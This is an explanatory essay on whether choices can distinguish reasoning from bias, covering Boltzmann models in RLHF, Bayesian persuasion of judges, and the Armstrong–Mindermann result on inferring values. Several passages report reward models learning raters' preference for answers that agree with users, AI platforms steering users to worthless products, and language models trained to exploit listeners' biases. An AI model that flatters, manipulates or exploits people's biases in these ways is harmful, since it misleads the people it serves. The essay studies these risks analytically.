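Regret is the utility difference multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse option. In the choice against drugs, the bias lowers regret from 0.27 to 0.10 because it pushes the patients towards what they already wanted, so an outcome test would not flag it. In the choice against radiotherapy, the same bias doubles their regret to 0.55. If surgery's utility had really risen, regret in that choice would be only 0.09, although the patients would behave in the same way.

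The radiotherapy test also depends on assumptions about how the survival figure affects patients. If the figure only made drugs look worse, it would not affect the choice between surgery and radiotherapy. If it made patients care 2.197 times as much about every difference between treatments, the predictions would be the same as with a higher β, because the formula contains only the product of β and utility. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

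The new option should also be a different kind of treatment. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula treats the paraphrases as separate options and together gives them about 91% of the probability. A second surgeon offering the same operation could distort a three-way menu in the same way. To check the formula itself, Pitis suggests testing whether the log-odds between two options change when other options are added or removed. With radiotherapy on the menu, the log-odds of surgery over drugs should stay at 2.197 under all three explanations, so a change would be evidence against the model but wouldn't favour any of the explanations.

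### Why an added bias looks like added utility

No further menu can separate the bias from the rise in utility. Write b(c) for the bias towards option c. Then

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)] + b(c)\big) = \exp\Big(\beta\Big[\mathbb{E}[U(c)] + \frac{b(c)}{\beta}\Big]\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary Boltzmann formula for an unbiased person who gets b(c)/β more utility from option c. The biased person and this unbiased person choose every option from every menu with the same probability, so more data does not help tell them apart. In the surgery example β is 1, so a bias of 1.197 in the log-odds has the same effect as 1.197 extra units of utility. If β were 0.5, it would have the same effect as 2.394 units.

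Pitis uses an equation of this form for another purpose. The added term there comes from a reference policy that training should not depart from too far, such as a language model's behaviour before RLHF. The algebra is the same whether we call the term a default, a bias or a taste.

Changing β separates a utility difference from a bias only if the bias does not scale with β. Suppose the patients are tired and β halves. A utility difference of 2.197 now leads 75% of them to choose surgery, whereas a difference of 1 plus a fixed bias of 1.197 leads 84.5% to do so. But the modeller can instead treat the bias as a distortion of how good surgery seems, and add it to the utility difference before multiplying by β. Both explanations then predict 75%.

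In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) note more generally that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the Boltzmann formula for some reward function. So if the reward function can vary freely with the situation, much more elaborate biases than a liking for reassuring figures can pass as preferences.

A modeller can remove that freedom by assuming that utility depends on outcomes, not on how they are described. Then, if the survival figure told the patients nothing new, it cannot have changed the utility of surgery, which leaves bias as the explanation. This rule seems sensible for medical statistics, but it is a normative assumption about which differences ought to matter to the patients, and the modeller did not learn it from their choices.

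### What happens to a biased label

In RLHF, the equivalence means that the chatbot learns to satisfy a rater's bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate. A shift in one direction does not average out, and the reward model can learn it as a difference in quality. Their main worry is raters working under prolonged stress, which they present as a hypothesis to test. There is better evidence for another bias. An analysis they cite of existing preference data found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views.

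Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to deal with biased labels while keeping the formula. A language model judge estimates how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β for that label. In their main experiment, each question had one correct answer and one that fitted a known bias, such as anchoring, and artificial labels favoured the biased answer by three to one. Models trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 2% of the time, compared with 67.6% when the judge set β. Before this training, the same model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

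The fixed values of β they tried ranged from 0.1 to 1, and all of them failed, unsurprisingly, because lowering β for every label mostly rescales the rewards and leaves the biased answer on top. If a question has three biased labels and one correct one, the correct answer earns the higher reward only if its β is more than three times that of each biased label. The ratings alone don't show which label should have the higher β, so the line between reasoning and bias depends here on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge was below 55%, it improved by at most one point.

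Unlike these questions, a choice between surgery and drugs may not have a correct answer. Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

Expressing bias as a low β also makes a suspect choice weaker evidence that the person prefers what she chose, without correcting for the direction in which she was pushed. It therefore works only if there are better labels to outweigh the suspect ones. If a researcher had only the choices made after the survival figure, lowering their β from 1 to 0.5 would double the inferred preference for surgery, from 2.197 to 4.394, because noisier choosers need a stronger preference to choose surgery 90% of the time.

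### A workable approximation?

Few people who use the model believe it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the Bradley-Terry version "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and says it is useful because it gives training a simple measure of error. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, say that Boltzmann models predict behavior accurately in new settings, without much data, when people are close to optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that even when the model is somewhat wrong, it still identifies the best actions if people choose those actions most often.

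That is a reasonable defence for many uses, such as predicting which goal someone is walking towards. It is much weaker for detecting manipulation, because a successful manipulator may well have made a worse option the most popular.

The evidence that human error is systematic is also strong. Besides framing, anchoring and loss aversion, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list people's tendency to misjudge high and low probabilities. People who are still finding out what they like are another case, since their mistakes presumably follow their current beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning.

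Some systematic errors show up as a poor fit to the Boltzmann model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that human preferences can run in cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No fixed utilities can produce a cycle in the model, because the three utility differences must add up to zero. If patients' utility for radiotherapy is 1 higher than for surgery, and their utility for surgery is 1 higher than for drugs, the model predicts that they will choose radiotherapy over drugs 88.1% of the time. If most of them chose drugs, the model wouldn't fit their choices, but we still wouldn't know which of the three preferences was the mistake.

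Laidlaw and Dragan focus on errors that persist over time. In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C to work. B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. With the reward function fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day, since it treats each day's error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan report that in some environments the model predicts people no better than a random baseline.

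Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of single trips. A policy's probability is proportional to exp(βJ), where J is its expected total reward. Four trips along route A are then good evidence that the commuter's policy is to take route A. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this model predicted real players far more accurately than the ordinary Boltzmann model did.

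Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution can represent a consistent mistake, but only because they specify the person's reward function in advance. The goal in the game Overcooked is to deliver soup, and they assume that the commuter in their other example wants the shortest route. If her reward function were unknown, four days on route A would be as good evidence that she likes the view as that she is making a mistake.

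## Where Bayesian models of belief put the line

The Boltzmann formula takes a person's beliefs as given, so it can't detect influence that works by changing them. Bayesian models cover such influence, treating the correct updating of beliefs as reasoning and any distortion of it as bias.

### Bayes' rule and Grether's rule

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, which is odds of 3 to 7. A witness then accuses the defendant. This witness accuses 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent ones, so an accusation is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The four is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

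$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the judge's odds of guilt before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the judge's odds after it. Here the evidence raises the odds from 3/7 to 12/7, and odds of 12/7 correspond to a 63.2% chance of guilt.

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a biased version with two exponents:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{a} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c}$$

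De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe Grether's rule as the most common specification of non-Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule is the case where the exponents a and c are both 1. Other values correspond to four familiar biases, and the table shows how each would affect the judge.

| Updating | a | c | Probability of guilt after the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 63.2% |
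| Base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 72.4% |
| Overweighting the prior | 1.5 | 1 | 52.9% |
| Under-inference | 1 | 0.5 | 46.2% |
| Over-inference | 1 | 1.5 | 77.4% |

Taking logarithms makes the rule linear, so researchers can estimate a and c by regression if they know a person's prior, the likelihood ratio and the posterior. That seems to give the process test the reasoning component it needs, which is a person with the same prior whose exponents are both 1.

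### A prosecutor who never lies

The standard model of persuasion in economics, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, has no biased people. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing how often it will report "guilty" for guilty and for innocent defendants. He must disclose both the design and the report to the judge.

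Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty. If the investigation always reports the truth, the judge convicts only that 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that accuses every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the judge's odds of guilt from 3/7 to 1, and this is enough for him to convict. Out of 100 defendants, he convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

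No other design can convict more than 60% of defendants. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to her prior. If the judge convicts a share q of defendants, each with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, then 0.5q can't exceed the prior of 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6. This average is the only limit on the prosecutor, since for any distribution of beliefs with that average, there is an investigation that produces it.

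Half the people this judge convicts are innocent, yet the case passes both tests from the earlier discussion of AI manipulation, because the judge updated correctly on a design he knew. His verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if he had heard no evidence and acquitted everybody.

Now suppose the judge's odds of guilt are always 1.5 times the Bayesian odds. At a prior of 0.3, Grether's rule gives this factor when a is about 0.52 and c is 1, so the judge is neglecting the base rate. He convicts once the Bayesian probability reaches 0.4. The prosecutor can therefore accuse 64.3% of innocent defendants and still get a conviction every time, which raises the conviction rate to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The extra 15 points are all convictions of innocent people, and the share of correct verdicts falls to 55%. Those 15 points would count as exploitation if manipulation were defined by departures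 from Bayes' rule.

### The same verdicts without a bias

A different judge applies Bayes' rule perfectly but starts from a prior of 0.391. His prior odds are 9/14, which is 1.5 times 3/7, so his posterior odds are also 1.5 times those of a Bayesian who starts from 3/7, whatever the evidence. He reaches the same verdict as the biased judge on every signal the prosecutor could design. De Clippel and Zhang treat the two cases as equivalent, so a problem in which a Bayesian judge and the prosecutor have different priors can be rewritten as one in which they share a prior and the judge is biased.

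With the prior of 0.391, the judge thinks more defendants are guilty, but he has no bias to exploit. By his own estimate the prosecutor's investigation does no harm, because he expects 60.9% of his verdicts to be right with or without it. If the true share is 30%, his prior is wrong, and the error helps the prosecutor. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) reports that a mistaken prior makes someone easier to persuade when she overestimates how often she and the persuader want the same thing, and harder when she underestimates it. The prosecutor and the judge both want to convict the guilty, so overestimating guilt makes the judge easier to persuade.

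We could ask the judge for his prior. If he says 0.3, his prior isn't 0.391, but he may still be a Bayesian. Perhaps he thinks that the investigation accuses innocent people 42.9% of the time, when the true figure is 64.3%. An accusation would then raise his odds that the defendant is guilty from 3/7 to 1, and he would convict.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) explains how someone could arrive at such a belief. It models an agent who gives some weight to the experiment as described to her and the rest to an alternative, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Suppose the prosecutor truthfully announces the 64.3%. The judge gives this two-thirds of the weight and gives one-third to the possibility that investigators never accuse the innocent, so he expects them to accuse 42.9% of innocent people. His belief in guilt after the report averages 0.375, above his prior of 0.3,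 so an observer who takes the announced design at face value would conclude that he leans towards guilt.

Whether this is a bias or a mistaken belief depends on how the judge came to hold it. If the prosecutor told him 42.9%, the fault is misrepresentation, which El-Sayed and colleagues list separately from exploiting biases. If the judge heard 64.3% and doubted it because earlier investigations had been careful, he may have reasoned well and been unlucky. If he accepts 64.3% and still thinks an accused person is as likely to be guilty as not, he has made an arithmetic error. His verdicts are the same in all three cases, but under a definition that mentions only Bayes' rule, only the last case involves a bias.

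Weaker evidence can narrow this down. If a witness accuses 60% of guilty people and 50% of innocent ones, and the judge's odds are always 1.5 times the Bayesian odds, he puts guilt at 43.5% after an accusation and 34.0% without one. Both are above the 30% he started with. No belief about the witness's reliability could produce that, because a Bayesian's possible posteriors can't all lie on the same side of her prior. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, call updating that meets this requirement "weakly Bayes plausible". So the mistaken belief explains the judge's response to the prosecutor's investigation but not his response to this witness.

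The judge may also have accurate beliefs and a lower standard of proof. If he starts at 0.3, understands the investigation and convicts at 0.4, the conviction rate is again 75%. This is an instance of the trade-off between planners and reward functions that Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The difference matters for manipulation because someone other than the judge may set the standard. *Bayesian Non-Persuasion* gives the example of jury instructions. The permissible wording of the law can affect a verdict without changing any juror's view of the facts, so anyone looking only for distorted beliefs would miss the influence.

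### When Bayes' rule is the wrong standard

Bayes' rule also requires an accurate model of where the evidence comes from. Suppose five witnesses accuse the defendant, and each accusation on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the witnesses are independent, the combined ratio is 32, and the probability of guilt rises from 30% to 93.2%. But if four of them are repeating what the first told them, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to 46.2%.

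De Clippel and Zhang show that someone who treats perfectly correlated signals as independent acts as if c equalled the number of signals. A judge who makes this mistake about the five witnesses acts as if c were 5. A second judge also calculates a combined ratio of 32, but he suspects that witnesses talk to one another and discounts the ratio by setting c to 0.2. His answer is exactly right if four of the witnesses were repeating the first. A prosecutor who coached the witnesses would therefore fool the first judge, even if that judge applied Bayes' rule correctly after assuming independence, but would not fool the second, whose exponent looks biased.

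*Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) notes that some work in statistics and machine learning recommends this kind of discounting, with a at 1 and c below 1, to guard against a misspecified model. Behavioural economists would call the same values an error. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) prove that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the learner's model is wrong. This doesn't justify every bias, but it means that an estimate of c alone can't show that someone reasoned badly.

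Some judgments look like errors because the model leaves out part of the evidence. In an example of the *weak evidence effect*, a juror becomes less sure that the defendant is guilty after the prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. Grether's rule with a positive c can't explain this, since evidence that points to guilt should raise the odds of guilt. But the prosecutor chose the witness, and if this was the best he could find, the case is probably weak. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) develops an explanation along these lines, in which the listener reasons about the speaker as well as the testimony.

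### How to persuade a biased judge

De Clippel and Zhang work out how a persuader who knows a person's biases should design evidence for them. They focus on updating rules that have a *distortion function*, which converts the correct Bayesian posterior into the posterior the person actually holds. Grether's rule has such a function, but correlation neglect does not, because the size of the error depends on how the signals are put together.

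The persuader then proceeds as in the ordinary model. For each Bayesian posterior, he works out what the biased person would believe, what she would do, and how much that is worth to him. He plots his payoff against the Bayesian posterior and draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff he can achieve. For the judge with inflated odds, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.4, so the curve rises in a straight line up to that point. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.75, which is the 75% conviction rate.

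Not every bias helps the persuader. Another common rule is *conservative Bayesianism*, in which a person's posterior is a weighted average of her prior and the Bayesian posterior. The table also includes a judge who gives his prior a weight of 20%.

| Judge | Convicts when the Bayesian probability reaches | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Odds inflated by 1.5 | 0.4 | 75% | 55% |
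| 20% weight on the prior | 0.55 | 54.5% | 75.5% |

The conservative judge gets more verdicts right than the rational one, because the prosecutor has to offer him better evidence. Similarly, in De Clippel and Zhang's model of a firm selling a product, a customer biased against the product may do better on average. They also prove that no two updating rules with invertible distortion functions can be ranked across all persuasion problems, so a Bayesian is neither the easiest nor the hardest to persuade. A person can therefore be biased without being exploitable, and the process test needs to check what a bias did in the particular case.

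A persuader's knowledge of someone's bias can help or hurt that person, so we can't use it to measure harm. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) shows that for linear biases, persuasion never leaves the receiver worse off than no persuasion. It then compares a sender who knows the receiver's bias with one who wrongly takes her for a Bayesian. In one example, the informed sender realises that a Bayesian posterior of 0.4 is enough to get the action he wants, so he offers weaker evidence than the uninformed sender, who aims for 0.5. The receiver is worse off than she would be with the uninformed sender. In another example, she is better off with the informed sender.

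Azrieli and Das add repetition, which doesn't help the prosecutor with a Bayesian judge but can help with a conservative one who never completely rules anything out. In their version of the example, the prior is 0.25, the judge gives his prior half the weight, and the best single investigation convicts a third of defendants. It proves the rest innocent, but the judge still puts their chance of guilt at 12.5%. The prosecutor can then order another test that would accuse every guilty person and one innocent person in 49. An accusation from that test raises the judge's estimate to exactly 0.5, enough to convict. This extra round raises convictions from 33.3% to 34.7%, and further rounds can raise them more. Convictions can't exceed 62.5%, because the probability of guilt the judge assigns to an innocent defendant never rises above the prior on average.

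This looks like a clear case of exploiting a bias, but Azrieli and Das also show that a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can gain from repetition. A doctor might have to tell a slow-updating patient the same true result several times before she acts on it. A process test would treat the doctor and the prosecutor alike, since both succeed by repeating something to a person who should have needed to hear it only once.

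*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that when the judge neglects base rates, the prosecutor can gain from a hearing that contains no evidence. Suppose the judge with an a of 0.52 applies Grether's rule afresh at each hearing. An empty first hearing moves his probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.391. At the second, he underweights this new prior in the same way, and the prosecutor can accuse 79.4% of innocent defendants and win 85.6% of cases. A sequence of hearings can therefore distinguish this judge from a Bayesian with a prior of 0.391, which single signals could not do. The Bayesian would ignore the empty hearing, so the prosecutor could not gain from it.

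In this example, Kobayashi finds that splitting the evidence brings a gain if and only if a is below 1, whatever the value of c. More generally, under mild technical conditions, timing can matter to the persuader if the updating rule is not *divisible*. A rule is divisible if a person reaches the same belief whether she takes in several pieces of evidence together or one by one.

Developers can train AI systems on these models of people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play courts that followed Bayes' rule, Grether's rule or one of two other biased rules, using trial records from London's Old Bailey. Small models trained as persuaders against a variety of these courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average than models trained only against Bayesian ones. The gain held when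 the listener was GPT-5-mini. All of these listeners were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would be as easy to persuade. Such training could produce a practice opponent for lawyers, but it also rewards a system for learning which biases make a listener give way.

### What the users of a manipulative platform do not know

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that manipulates users who follow Bayes' rule. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Some bad products are "glossy", meaning an attractive surface hides their faults for a while. A bad product without gloss eventually produces bad news for the user who buys it, but a glossy one produces none until the gloss wears off. Users can't observe a product's value directly, so they infer it from whether bad news arrives.

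Users know that glossy products exist and how common they are among bad ones, and they allow for this when they update their beliefs. With AI, the platform can use data on similar users to tell which products start out glossy. The only thing users don't understand is that the platform has this information, so they infer nothing from which product it offers them or at what price.

Suppose half the products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. A user thinks a new product has a 50% chance of being good, so the platform charges her 0.50, because the price in this model always equals her expected value. She keeps buying it and no bad news arrives, so she reasons that it must be either good or glossy. Good products are twice as common as glossy ones, so her estimate rises towards 67%, and the price rises with it. Her estimate would be correct for a product picked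 at random, but the platform picked this one because it was glossy, and it is worth nothing.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, both of the user's exponents in Grether's rule are 1 throughout. Nothing in the model would therefore count as manipulation if the word meant causing departures from Bayes' rule, although the paper has "manipulation" in its title. The paper uses the word for changes in behaviour that harm the user, which amounts to comparing her outcomes with those on the platform before AI. When gloss lasts a long time, AI raises profits and lowers users' welfare, and offering more products can make this worse. When gloss wears off quickly, the platform does better by steering people towards good products, so users gain too. Users are equally unaware of what the platform knows in both cases.

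Acemoglu and colleagues say that this unawareness "could be interpreted as a behavioral bias", but they prefer to think that most users don't understand what platforms can do. Users who did understand could reason like the juror who asks why the prosecutor called such a weak witness. In one equilibrium, fully rational users treat any offer other than the product they already rate highest as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its information at all.

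Their public descriptions of the work sound more psychological. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi mentions that platforms can predict impulse buying and profit from it. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, includes behavioural biases among the things that can make a product look better than it is. Such biases may well produce gloss in practice, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

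The remedy depends on whether users are biased or ignorant. If they lack a fact, telling them should help, and transparency is one of the three policies that Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. But the Brookings summary says it is unclear whether such information would change behaviour much. Calling this a bias would be easier to defend if users knew that the platform could spot glossy products and still trusted its offers.

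### How far behaviour can test for Bayesian updating

Choices alone reveal little about how people update their beliefs. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) studies people who learn over time and concludes that, with finite choice data, "Bayesian updating itself is not testable". If its model can explain a set of choices, it can do so with beliefs produced by Bayesian updating.

Researchers can test more when they already know what a person wants and what she believed at the start. *Revealed Information* (2024) sets out when information the researcher never sees could explain such a person's choices. Suppose a judge convicts whenever he thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If he convicts 75% of defendants, his prior probability of guilt must be at least 0.375. If we know that his prior is 0.3 and that he understands the evidence, he can't be a Bayesian. Without both facts,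 we can't tell from the conviction rate whether he is one.

Researchers can ask people for their beliefs in a laboratory, but *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) points out that an experiment tests both how subjects update and what they suppose the experiment to be. If nothing restricts those suppositions, "anything goes", and every pattern of behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or stubbornness.

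The judge with the weak witness shows how this can happen. His probability of guilt rose above 30% whatever the witness did, which no view of the witness could explain. But he might think that the police drop a third of cases against innocent people before any witness testifies. Reaching the witness stage would then be evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. He would have lowered his estimate if the police had dropped the case, and his beliefs average 30% once we include that possibility. Nobody asks him about that possibility, so he never mentions it. The same supposition could explain why an empty hearing changes his estimate.

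Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating does have testable implications when an experiment's design limits what subjects can suppose, as it plausibly does when the information is generated during the experiment. For example, if an experimenter draws a ball from an urn in front of a subject, the subject has little reason to think that somebody selected the result. This approach works in a laboratory, but a platform's users are right to suspect that somebody selected the information they see.

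In 2021, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test of Bayesian updating that needs only a record of someone's beliefs over time. A Bayesian who keeps changing her mind must, on average, be growing more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measure *movement* by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares, and *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. If her possible new beliefs at each step average out to her prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The table applies this to three judges in the prosecutor example, averaging over the cases that actually come up.

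| Judge | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a prior of 0.3 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
| States a prior of 0.3, odds inflated by 1.5 | 0.0525 | 0.0225 |
| Bayesian with a prior of 0.391 | 0.0471 | 0.0507 |

The judge with inflated odds moves his beliefs more than twice as far as his gain in certainty justifies, and we can see this without knowing anything about the investigation. However, a Bayesian who starts at 0.3 and wrongly thinks that investigators accuse only 42.9% of innocent people produces exactly the same figures. The Bayesian with the wrong prior also fails the test, though by a small margin that would take many cases to detect. A failed test therefore shows that either the person's updating or her assumptions about the world are wrong.

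Tests against real outcomes have the same limit. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) compares the spread of people's forecasts with the spread of actual outcomes, which works even when the two come from separate datasets. If people have rational expectations, the outcomes that follow any given forecast should average out to that forecast. Data on Americans' expected earnings strongly rejected this, although forecasts were right on average across the whole group. People may have misread the evidence about their own prospects, or read it correctly but with a mistaken idea of how the labour market works.

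## Why behaviour cannot show where reasoning ends and bias begins

In the Boltzmann model, a bias towards surgery looks the same as a liking for surgery, and in the Bayesian model, a biased judge looks the same as one with a different prior or a lower standard of proof. These are cases of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that unless we assume something about how a person turns her wants into actions, her behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

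A simple example is a shopper visiting a website that sells a kitchen gadget. Her whole policy is to buy the gadget if the site shows her an advert for it, and not to buy it otherwise.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. It already knows the person's full policy and how the world responds to her actions, so it can predict everything she does and has nothing left to learn from watching her. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

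- For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The proof is two lines long, and the paper calls it trivial. For the first part, choose any reward function R and let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. The second part only states what "can produce" means.

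So the shopper's purchases don't rule out any reward function. She may love the gadget, hate it, or care only about something unrelated. Her purchases rule out only the few planners that could not have produced her policy under any reward function, such as a planner that never buys anything.

An AI system that has to act on her behalf can't escape the problem by playing safe. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 about systems whose reward signal may be corrupted:

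$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

Here π is the system's policy. The left-hand side is the policy's worst regret across all reward functions, which is always at least half the worst regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so the shopper can lose at most 2 from a single decision about the gadget. If the system tosses a coin to decide for her, her expected loss is at most 1, and no other way of deciding can lower that maximum.

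### Degenerate explanations and mirror images

Most of the explanations that Theorem 1 allows are silly, and an observer cannot find an informative one just by looking for a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs, which they call *degenerate*, that are simple and fit any policy but are uninformative.

The first combines an indifferent planner, like the one in the proof, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the shopper wants nothing and follows the rule "buy if there is an advert".

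Another uses a *greedy* planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The shopper then wants to buy when she sees an advert, wants not to buy when she doesn't, and gets what she wants each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that we can trivially describe many kinds of behaviour as maximising utility, including that of an "agent" that does nothing.

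The remaining pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does, so in this version the shopper always does what she least wants to do.

The same reversal works on any explanation, including a sensible one. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats R the way p would treat −R. It follows that

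$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Every explanation therefore has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour but in which the person wants the opposite. Suppose we think the shopper doesn't want the gadget but the advert makes her buy it anyway. In the mirror image, she wants it but turns it down every time until an advert makes her buy it.

Such a mirror image can be plausible. If the website sold smoke alarms instead of gadgets, many people would say that she had been meaning to get one for years and the advert finally got her to do it. If it sold scratch cards, they would probably say that the advert had exploited her. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in their judgements must come from what they already think about smoke alarms and scratch cards.

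The reversal can also be read as a change of notation. Engineers often write down costs instead of rewards, and minimising the cost −R is the same as maximising the reward R. The mirror image becomes a rival theory when somebody takes −R to be what the person wants, for instance by building an AI system to maximise it. The mathematics doesn't determine which reading is correct.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

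Occam's razor is the principle that when several theories fit the data equally well, we should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of something. A row of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because the program has to contain the record itself. An observer who applies Occam's razor in this form starts by giving each explanation a probability that halves with every extra bit (binary digit) in its program.

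Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the shopper and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, which have short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, negating both, and turning a policy into an indifferent planner. A language is *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into a degenerate pair, or into its mirror image, adds at most c bits.

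According to Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs in such a language are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the person's policy. For example, the simplest pair for a real person might take a million bits, with c equal to 100. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns that pair's program into one for the person's policy. Further instructions then wrap the policy in an indifferent planner and attach a zero reward function. The result is a program for the first degenerate pair, and it has at most 1,000,100 bits. Programs for the other two pairs can be built the same way.

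By Proposition 8, the descriptions of a pair and its mirror image differ in length by at most c bits. This is because reversing the signs in either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits to the description.

These two propositions show that simplicity doesn't count heavily against the bad explanations, provided that c is small. But c must be quite small, because each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability. A gap of 100 bits is tiny compared with a million, but it makes the shorter explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable at the outset, and even ten bits make it 1,024 times as probable. An observer committed to one language might therefore strongly prefer the sensible account to its mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that the gap reflects the language rather than the person, since a language that stores penalties instead of rewards might reverse it. That reply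 is fair, but the result then depends on treating differences of up to c bits as meaningless.

The paper never gives a value for c, saying only that it should be one "that we feel is intuitively low enough". In the public reviews from NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a referee complained that the central claim probably held but meant little without an upper limit on c. The published version states the result differently from the one the referee saw, but still sets no limit.

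Other measures of simplicity have a similar problem. The greedy pair is slow to compute, because calculating the reward for each possible action means running the person's whole policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise running time. The indifferent planner avoids the penalty because it never uses the reward function. The greedy planner avoids it if it can inspect the reward function's program, detect that this is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. The paper only sketches the proof.

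Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone doesn't help, because a greedy planner and a zero reward function are each about as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids, such as a pair that describes a person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument informally. In a note above the post, the editor cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every technique engineers use to keep a machine-learning model simple. The editor still regards it as suggestive for those techniques.

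### Are sensible explanations more complicated?

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open the possibility that the sensible pair is the simplest. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a reasonable pair, meaning one compatible with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they point out that anyone who could define "reasonable" formally would have come close to solving the whole problem.

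Part of their case is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each product, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

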